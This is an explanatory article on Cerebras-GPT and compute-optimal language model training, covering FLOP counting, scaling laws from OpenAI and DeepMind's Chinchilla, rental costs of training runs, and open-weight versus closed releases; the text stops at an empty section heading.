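# Cerebras-GPT and compute-efficient open language models: what they show about access to frontier capability

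## What a training budget buys: parameters, tokens and compute

Cerebras-GPT is a family of seven language models that Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of AI chips, released in March 2023 for anyone to download. The models range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Cerebras trained them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reported a year earlier in its Chinchilla study as giving the lowest error for a fixed computing budget. The models are part of a wider effort to get more out of each unit of computation, which matters most to universities and small companies that cannot match the spending of the largest laboratories. How much this effort has helped them can be worked out by hand from a few quantities.

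### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and Cerebras-GPT has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model calculates these probabilities from the input using adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size means its number of parameters, written N.

The parameters start out random. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true tokens more probable. Cerebras-GPT was pre-trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, books and computer code.

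Training aims to lower a score called loss. For one prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one hundredth gives 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text the model has not trained on and report it in nats per token. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) reports a loss of 2.608 for its smallest model and 1.572 for its largest. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 7 percent and 21 percent for the correct token.

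Inference means running the trained model with its parameters fixed. To write a reply, the program computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so every output token requires additional compute.

### Counting the operations

Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers. Language models consist almost entirely of large tables of parameters, called matrices, and most of the work is multiplying lists of numbers by them. For example, a matrix with 3 rows and 4 columns has 12 parameters. When the chip multiplies a list of 4 numbers by this matrix, it multiplies each parameter by one of the inputs and adds the product to a running total. This takes 12 multiplications and 12 additions, or two operations per parameter. The same ratio holds for a matrix of any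 size, so passing one token through a model of N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs.

Inference needs only this forward pass. The largest Cerebras-GPT model therefore spends about 26 billion FLOPs on each token.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. At every matrix it must do this for the inputs, so that it can hand the result back to the layer before, and for the parameters, so that the algorithm can adjust them. Each of these takes another multiplication as large as the original one. The backward pass thus costs 4N, both passes together cost 6N, and a run over D tokens of training text costs

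C ≈ 6ND FLOPs.

Cerebras trained its 13-billion-parameter model on 257.1 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 2.0 × 10²² FLOPs. Dey and colleagues report 2.3 × 10²², about 15 percent more. Their reported figures are 18 percent above the formula for the 6.7-billion model and 28 percent above it for the 2.7-billion model. Part of the gap comes from attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens of a passage with one another. These comparisons take operations that involve no parameters, and their share of the total shrinks as the matrices grow wider. The formula is close enough for a budget, since the price of a chip varies by more than that within a year. For recent models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, N has to count only those active parameters.

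The formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, so a compute budget can go to either. The 2.0 × 10²² FLOPs that train a model with 13 billion parameters on 257 billion tokens could also train one with 6.5 billion parameters on 514 billion tokens, or one with 26 billion parameters on 129 billion tokens. The resulting models would not be equally good, and the 26-billion-parameter model would need four times as much compute per token to run as the 6.5-billion one. The split that gives the lowest loss has to be found by experiment, and the accepted answer changed between 2020 and 2022.

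If a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and training takes 120N² FLOPs. Doubling the model's size therefore quadruples the training compute but only doubles the compute needed to process each token at inference. Total inference compute can still exceed training compute. Processing T tokens takes 2NT FLOPs, which equals the training compute of 6ND when T = 3D, whatever the size of the model. For the largest Cerebras-GPT model, that is about 770 billion tokens. A busy commercial service will process that many, but a model that a university group trains in order to study it may never come close.

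### From operations to dollars

Dividing a training run's FLOPs by the speed that the chip achieves gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the price of a chip-hour gives the cost. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many cloud companies rent out. Its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. Training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An achieved speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, or 40 percent of the peak, is a reasonable assumption.

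At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second per H100, training the largest Cerebras-GPT model, which used 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, takes about 16,000 chip-hours. That is nearly two years on one H100, or ten days on 64 of them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than four thousand times larger, takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 rental prices from mid-October 2026. An index of completed rentals from smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 per hour, and the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Together they give a sensible price range, but the gap between them does not measure a discount because they come from different data and different days.

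| Training run | Chip-hours | Rent at $2.74 | Rent at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs (largest Cerebras-GPT) | 16,000 | $44,000 | $56,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 69 million | $190 million | $245 million |

Cerebras used its own chips, so the upper row is the price of repeating the run on hardware that others can rent. Both rows cover one successful run and exclude trial runs, staff and data. They assume the hardware runs at 40 percent of peak speed throughout; at 30 percent, each figure rises by a third.

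GPU rents change so much that a dollar figure for a training run means little without its date. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis reports in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* that its H100 index fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. At the 2023 price, the Cerebras-GPT run would have cost about $106,000. One-year contract prices, however, rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and by then the cloud companies had no on-demand capacity left to sell. 정 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in September, in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, that the H100 price on Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month, apparently because companies could not get enough of the newer chips. Nvidia's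 later B200 rented for $6.75 on the same platform, so it is cheaper for training only if it does more than about twice as much work per hour.

In a chip shortage, a trainer running the smaller job in the table, which needs 64 chips for ten days, can wait or pay slightly more than usual. Nobody can assemble 100,000 chips from hourly listings, so a trainer that needs that many needs long contracts or its own data centers. The table's $190 million is therefore more a measure of scale than a price anyone could pay on the day.

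The same conversion works for inference. Generating a million tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model takes 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 65 seconds on an H100 at the speed assumed above, which costs about five cents. This is a minimum, because when a model writes one token at a time, the chip often spends longer fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them, and a rented chip costs the same whether or not it is busy. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running current downloadable models on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are never idle. Customer prices don't necessarily follow chip costs. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026.

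### Why each gain costs more than the last

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies another by a corresponding fixed factor, wherever one starts. Loss falls with training compute in roughly this way. A formula fitted to measurements of this kind is a scaling law, and the one that Dey and colleagues fitted to their own models is

L = (C / 5.984 × 10²²)^−0.0737 + 0.5066,

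where L is the loss on test text from the Pile and C is the training compute in FLOPs. The constant 0.5066 stands for error that no amount of compute would remove. Some such floor must exist, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, though its exact value depends on stretching the curve far beyond the models that produced it. Everything above the floor shrinks with compute, and slowly, because the exponent is so small. Doubling the compute takes 5 percent off the part above the floor, and ten times the compute takes off 16 percent.

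Rearranging the formula gives the cost of training a model to a particular loss. The table assumes the same speed as before and the lower of the two October rental prices.

| Loss | Training FLOPs | Chip-hours | Rent at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.8 × 10²² | 12,400 | $34,000 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 × 10²² | 45,500 | $125,000 |
| 1.4 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 192,000 | $530,000 |
| 1.3 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 960,000 | $2.6 million |

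Each step down the table lowers the loss by 0.1 nats. The first step multiplies the compute by 3.7, the second by 4.2 and the last by 5.0. From the top row to the bottom, compute grows 78-fold, while the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 20 to 27 percent. Only the top row lies within the range of models that Cerebras trained, so the others are extrapolations. In one test of such extrapolation, a similar curve fitted to the models of up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.5 percent. The curve's constants are specific to these models and this text. Better data or a better design gives a different curve, so a later model can reach the same quality with less compute.

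### What loss leaves out

A developer might pay half a million dollars to lower a model's loss by 0.1 nats because small differences in loss tend to go with visible differences in ability. Between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT models, the loss fell from 1.834 to 1.572, and average accuracy on seven tests of common-sense reasoning and reading rose from 46 to 57 percent.

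A model with lower loss does not always do better on other tests. Dey and colleagues compared their models with Pythia, a family from the non-profit research group EleutherAI that has one version trained on the Pile and another trained on a copy with repeated passages removed. At 2.8 billion parameters, the version trained on the cleaned copy had slightly worse loss (1.724 against 1.720) but a better average on the seven tests (52.6 percent against 51.3). The other version probably had lower loss because its training text included some of the passages used to measure loss. Loss figures are also directly comparable only when they are measured on the same text with the same vocabulary. A model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it is just as good. The Cerebras team therefore had to convert every figure to a common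 vocabulary before comparing models.

Next-token prediction does not directly test some qualities of a model, such as factual accuracy and toxicity, and the Cerebras-GPT team did not check its models for either. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, which it learns to do in later, usually shorter stages of training. Many recent models also do better on hard problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This does not change the pre-training loss, but it adds compute each time the user runs the model, at 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters.

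### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Who can use a model, and for how much, depends on what its maker releases. *Open Language Models*, a lecture by Lambert (2026), draws the distinctions that most people in the field now use. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama and the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so others can repeat, change or study the training. Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are open-source. Claude and the main GPT models are closed. Their makers keep the parameters private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send text and get text back.

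Users of an open-weight model avoid the 6ND FLOPs of training and need compute only for inference, about 2N FLOPs per token, on a chip of their choosing. They do not get the means to train the next model, since the parameters alone do not show what text the model was trained on or in what order. An open-source release supplies that information, but using it to train a model still takes chip-hours. Customers of a closed model need no chips, but they pay whatever the seller charges and can use the model only as long as the seller offers it.

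The categories have no sharp boundaries. Nvidia publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models but not all of it. Downloadable models may also come with conditions. DeepSeek's MIT license and Qwen's Apache 2.0 license allow nearly any use, including resale, but the license of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert does not count licenses with such conditions as open-source, and notes that courts have not yet tested many of them.

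Cerebras-GPT is open-source under this definition because Cerebras released its parameters and code, and its training data, the Pile, was already public. Older papers use the term more loosely. In 2023, Dey and colleagues called Meta's OPT open-source because researchers could download its parameters, whereas Lambert lists it as open-weight.

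## 2020 to 2022: from ever larger models to more data per parameter

The earliest widely used rule for splitting compute between parameters and tokens came from OpenAI in January 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues) fitted power laws to the losses of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. In this fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is the training compute. The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as many tokens. Later papers often quote these factors as 5.5 and 1.8.

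In 2022 DeepMind repeated OpenAI's 2020 scaling study with larger models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Between the two studies, several of the richest laboratories trained models that were far too large for the compute they used.

### Why OpenAI favored size

The OpenAI team described the loss as a sum of two terms:

L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

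Here S is the number of times the training algorithm updates the parameters. Doubling the updates cuts the second term by 41 percent, while doubling the parameters cuts the first by only 5 percent. The update term shrinks to almost nothing early in training, but the size term hardly falls unless the model grows enormously, so most of any extra compute has to go into making the model larger.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that reaching a given loss takes the least compute if training stops while the model is still about 10 percent above the loss it would reach with unlimited training. Researchers at the time usually trained to within about 2 percent. The team estimated that a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 percent less compute. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

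*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* offers no theory to explain its power laws and predicts that they will fail at some scale. Its rule for using more compute adds training text so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below what that amount of text could support. The paper estimates that this happens at around 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and describes that point as many orders of magnitude away. A training run reached roughly that size within two years.

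### GPT-3 and the 300-billion-token habit

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one in which every token passes through all the parameters). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the smooth fall in loss with scale as a reason for building it. They expected a larger model to be better at learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and it was.

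Microsoft and Nvidia followed with the largest dense model of the period, which they described in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
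| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

It is unclear how much OpenAI contributed to this. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, say the 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives a similar account. But all five models in the table are smaller than the rule advised. For GPT-3's compute, about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, OpenAI's published constants give roughly 310 billion parameters and only 150 billion tokens.

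The figure of 300 billion tokens looks more like a habit that other laboratories picked up from GPT-3 than a result of limited data. DeepMind trained each of its six Gopher models, which ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind's English-language collection, MassiveText, held 2.35 trillion tokens, of which each training run used 12.8 percent.

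The largest model, usually called Gopher, trained on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It beat the best earlier language models on about 81 percent of the tasks for which comparable results existed. It was also expensive to run, so Rae and colleagues looked for ways to get similar quality from a smaller model. They tried distillation, training a 1.4-billion-parameter student model on the outputs of a 7.1-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better) of 28.6, compared with 29.5 for a model of the same size trained on text alone and 21.7 for the teacher. The team judged that none of its compression methods had been remarkably successful. DeepMind soon found that training a small model on more text was a simpler way to make it strong.

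### How DeepMind measured the best split

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated in three ways how best to split compute between model size and training data.

One estimate came from the training curves, which plot a model's loss against the compute used to train it so far. A small model's curve drops early and then flattens, while a large model's curve drops later, because each token takes more compute, but ends lower. When the curves of many models share a chart, their lower edge, which the team called the envelope, marks the lowest loss that any run reached for each amount of compute. To trace it, the team trained each size of model four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At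 1,500 points along the envelope, they recorded the size of the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had seen. Both grew as C^0.50, where C is the compute used.

The team made another estimate by training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, giving every model as many tokens as its budget allowed. A model that is too small for the budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve at each budget. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. As the compute budget C increased, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the best token count as C^0.51.

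The team also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The best fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

### From the formula to a ratio

The best split for a budget C is the pair of N and D that makes L as small as possible while 6ND = C. Replacing D with C/6N leaves a loss that depends only on N:

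L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N lowers the middle term and raises the last one. At the bottom of the valley the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Together with 6ND = C, this has the solution

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

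D/N = (1/G²)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β were equal, the last exponent would be zero and the best ratio of tokens to parameters would be the same for every compute budget. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about 0.10, so ten times the compute raises the best ratio by only about 25 percent. Under OpenAI's rule, the ratio falls as C^−0.46, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it to about a third.

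| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |
| DeepMind, envelope of training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times each |
| DeepMind, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| DeepMind, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |

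DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget experiment on two other datasets. It found an exponent of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens on a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens on computer code.

The exponents describe only how the best model size and token count grow with compute. The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends on their actual values, on which DeepMind's three estimates agreed less well. The envelope gives 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21 for one with a trillion, while the fixed budgets give 20 and 27. The fitted formula gives 27 for 1 billion parameters, 61 for 67 billion and 94 for a trillion. The figure of 20 therefore comes from the first two estimates, and other researchers later corrected the constants of the fitted formula.

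### Why the two laboratories disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. It typically rises during a short warm-up and then falls gradually, because small steps at the end let the model reach a lower loss. The OpenAI team used the same schedule for nearly all its runs. The learning rate warmed up for 3,000 updates, then declined to zero by update 250,000, after about 131 billion tokens.

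The OpenAI team estimated how a model would do with less training by reading off its loss partway through one of these long runs. After 10 billion tokens, however, the learning rate had barely begun to fall, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made short training look worse than it was. The distortion was greatest at small compute budgets, where the best runs are shortest, and it made small models trained on many tokens look like the best choice. Because these sizes were too small, the best model size appeared to climb steeply as compute grew. The team had compared several learning rate schedules and seen little difference between them, but those runs continued until the loss stopped improving.

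DeepMind also used models with more than 500 million parameters in most of its runs, while many of OpenAI's runs used models with fewer than 100 million.

Porian and colleagues later tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that the fixed schedule did mislead OpenAI, but mostly through its warm-up, and that other choices also mattered. When they imitated OpenAI's setup, the best model size grew as roughly C^0.84. The exponent fell to 0.70 when they counted the operations in the model's last layer, which OpenAI had left out and which make up a large share of the total in small models. It fell to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, which in OpenAI's setup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, as long as the entire best training run for the smallest budgets. Timing the fall in the learning rate to match the length of each run lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning settings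 such as the learning rate and the number of tokens per update separately for each model size then brought it to about 0.50, DeepMind's figure.

### Spending Gopher's budget again

Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 120N² FLOPs, so the best size for a compute budget C is N = √(C/120). Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, while Rae and colleagues had counted 6.31 × 10²³. The lower figure would have suited a model with about 69 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, GPT-3's compute would have suited a model with 51 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG's would have suited one with 85 billion.

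DeepMind tested its rule against OpenAI's on a small scale by training two models with 10²¹ FLOPs each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what OpenAI's rule recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to what DeepMind's recommended. The larger model trained on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller one on about 60 billion, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

For the full-scale test, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide. This quarters the number of parameters because the matrices in each layer shrink in both dimensions. The table compares the two models' accuracy in percent.

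| Test | What it measures | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 academic subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied language and reasoning tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension, high-school level | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions, with 64 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 28.2 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 80.8 | 79.2 |
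| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, equally well on two and worse on four. Its average score was above the 63.4 percent that a group of 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later. The gains over Gopher were largest on tests of knowledge and reading and close to zero on common sense. Three of the four subjects on which Chinchilla did worse were college mathematics, econometrics and formal logic. Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as much text as Gopher, which probably included more of the facts needed for the knowledge tests. That would explain the pattern, though two models are too few to confirm it.

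The fitted formula attributes 0.05 nats of Gopher's loss to its limited size and 0.25 to its limited training text. For Chinchilla, which is smaller but was trained on more text, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. The extra text lowers the loss by more than the smaller size raises it, so the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94.

By this formula, the ideal model for Gopher's budget would have had only 40 billion parameters, but its predicted loss was 1.93, hardly better than Chinchilla's. Loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so missing it slightly does little harm. The team chose a size at the top of the 40-to-70-billion range for practical reasons related to data and computing efficiency.

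Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from changes unrelated to how compute was split between parameters and data. DeepMind also switched to a better training algorithm, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, slightly changed the mixture of texts, and dropped a text-cleaning step that had turned exponents into ordinary digits. In a comparison on a model with 680 million parameters, the new algorithm and the more precise copy together clearly lowered the loss, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure how much these changes contributed at 70 billion parameters. They also warned that because Chinchilla was trained on more web text, its training data was more likely than Gopher's to include some of the text used to measure loss, so they gave more weight to tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench.

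### What the paper left uncertain

The team had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and trained each once. The largest fixed budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 1/190 of Gopher's, and the team had no runs in between to check the extrapolation. They also assumed that the best model size follows a power law, although their own data showed it growing more slowly than that at the largest budgets. If that continued, following the rule would still produce models that are too large.

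All the runs behind the rule used each piece of text less than once, so the rule did not cover developers who run out of text and must repeat it. Chinchilla already repeated some of its training data, going through the web pages 1.24 times on average and through Wikipedia 3.4 times. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, nine times as many as MassiveText contained.

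The word "optimal" covers training compute only. Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out that a model could be anywhere between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size for only 20 percent more training compute, and that the smaller end of this range made sense for anyone who would use the model heavily, because smaller models take less compute to run. DeepMind mentioned this benefit of Chinchilla's size but did not include it in its calculation.

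A model trained with more compute could still outperform one with a better split between parameters and data. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 768 billion tokens with about five times Chinchilla's compute. It beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks despite having only 1.4 tokens per parameter. In a summary for general readers, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's researchers estimated that Google would have used its compute better by training a model with 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens.

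### A published method and a private model

The paper's findings offered a saving to developers outside the large laboratories. By DeepMind's fitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion training tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, between a quarter and a third of the compute Gopher used. At the chip speed and the lower rental price assumed earlier, that would cost about $280,000 at October 2026 rates, compared with $1.1 million for Gopher's compute. The paper included its method, its constants and a table of model sizes with the compute and tokens each one needs, so anyone with a budget could look up what size of model to train and on how many tokens.

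DeepMind shared nothing else that an outsider would have needed. The document describing Chinchilla's intended uses lists DeepMind's own researchers as the model's users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly." DeepMind had also declined to distribute MassiveText or the software that cleaned it. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needs a quarter of the compute for each token it writes. At two bytes per parameter, it also needs about 140 GB of memory instead of 560 GB, but in 2022 only DeepMind could benefit from these savings.

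Outsiders therefore had to find their own text, and they needed far more of it under the new rule than under the old one. The Pile, the public collection that Cerebras later used, held about 800 GB, compared with 10.5 TB in MassiveText. The Pile contains between 200 and 300 billion tokens, depending on the vocabulary. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 10 to 15 billion parameters in one pass, and the largest model that Cerebras released the following year had 13 billion.

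## March 2023: how Cerebras-GPT was trained

Outsiders could not rerun the experiments behind the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter because they did not have DeepMind's training text, so Cerebras set out to repeat the result on public text. It released its seven models and their code on March 28, 2023, and Dey and colleagues published the full account in April.

The design of Cerebras-GPT closely follows GPT-3. The main difference is that every layer of Cerebras-GPT compares each token with all the tokens before it, while every other layer of GPT-3 compares it with only some of them. The team either set a model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model, at about 80 times the number of layers or copied the shape of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The team left newer design features for later work.

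| Parameters | Layers | Width | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 10 | 768 | 2.2 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 256 million | 14 | 1,088 | 5.1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 590 million | 18 | 1,536 | 11.8 billion | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 26.3 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 53.0 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 133.2 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
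| 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 257.1 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |

The largest model has 117 times as many parameters as the smallest and took almost 9,000 times as much compute to train. It used three quarters of the compute for the whole family, and the five smallest models together used less than 5 percent. At the chip speed and lower rental price assumed earlier, repeating the 590-million-parameter run would cost about $120, compared with $44,000 for the largest model's run.

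Cerebras counted 371 billion tokens in the Pile's training text, more than the 200 to 300 billion mentioned earlier, and even the largest run used only about 70 percent of them. Cerebras also found that shuffling passages across the entire collection, instead of within a window of a few thousand documents, lowered the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

### Testing the ratio

A model's loss usually keeps falling as it trains on more text, so a run with 40 tokens per parameter will reach a lower loss than a run of the same model with 20. But the longer run uses twice as much compute. To judge how efficiently each run used compute, Dey and colleagues compared its loss with the loss that models trained on 20 tokens per parameter reach with the same compute.

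Cerebras varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters for the three smallest models, which had 111 million, 256 million and 590 million parameters. Each did best with 20 to 30 tokens per parameter, and the losses hardly changed between 20 and 40. Retraining the same small model with different random starting values and a different order of text changed the loss by about 0.35 percent, and most of the differences between ratios were no larger than that.

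The team also estimated the penalty for missing the best ratio by reading points off a chart in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and fitting a curve to them:

ΔL = 0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))²

τ is the number of tokens per parameter and ΔL is the fractional increase in loss for the same compute. The increase is 0.3 percent at 40 tokens per parameter, 1.1 percent at 80 and 3 percent at 200. The curve was fitted at three compute budgets and had a low error at a fourth. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which trained on far more tokens per parameter at most sizes, also fell close to it.

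This evidence supports a broad region around 20 tokens per parameter better than it supports exactly 20. The formula has its minimum at 20 because the team built it that way, and the 0.3 percent penalty at 40 is too small to detect against noise of 0.35 percent. The team claims only that 20 is nearly compute-optimal for models like these on the Pile. A developer who chose 40 would need only about 6 percent more compute to make up for this penalty.

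### The fitted law

The seven runs gave the scaling law introduced earlier:

L = (C / 5.984 × 10²²)^−0.0737 + 0.5066

The table compares the measured losses with the values that the formula gives for each model's compute.

| Parameters | Measured loss | Loss from the formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.608 | 2.603 | +0.2% |
| 256 million | 2.349 | 2.369 | −0.8% |
| 590 million | 2.181 | 2.168 | +0.6% |
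| 1.3 billion | 1.997 | 1.992 | +0.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.834 | 1.849 | −0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.704 | 1.687 | +1.0% |
| 13 billion | 1.572 | 1.580 | −0.5% |

Doubling the compute of the largest run, to 4.6 × 10²² FLOPs, would lower the predicted loss by 3.4 percent, from 1.580 to 1.526. At 20 tokens per parameter, that compute would train a model with about 18 billion parameters on about 364 billion tokens. That is nearly all of the Pile, so another doubling would require text from outside it.

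According to its download page, Cerebras trained the models from smallest to largest, refitting the scaling law as it went and using it to predict the next model's loss. If a run had strayed from the prediction, the team would have known something was wrong before spending most of the money.

A 1 percent difference in loss takes a lot of compute to close. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached the loss that the formula gives for 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 18 percent less than the run actually used. The learning rate schedule may also have made the gains from scale look slightly too large. Every model warmed up over 375 million tokens, which is 17 percent of the smallest run but only 0.15 percent of the largest, and Porian and colleagues later found that a long warm-up makes short runs look worse than they should.

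In *Cerebras GPT 13B Underperforms Scaling Law Predictions?*, a post on the download page's discussion board, RylanSchaeffer wrote that the largest model did worse than a power law would predict on text the poster had chosen. This is a single report, and the poster had split the model across several chips, which may have affected the result.

The company also applied the method to languages with much less text. In later slides, Cerebras (2024) described Arabic models with up to 30 billion parameters and only 55 billion tokens of Arabic to train them on. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of less than 3 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model was only marginally better than the 13-billion-parameter one, which suggested that the team had run out of data, so it mixed other text with the Arabic.

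### Tuning a small model for a large one

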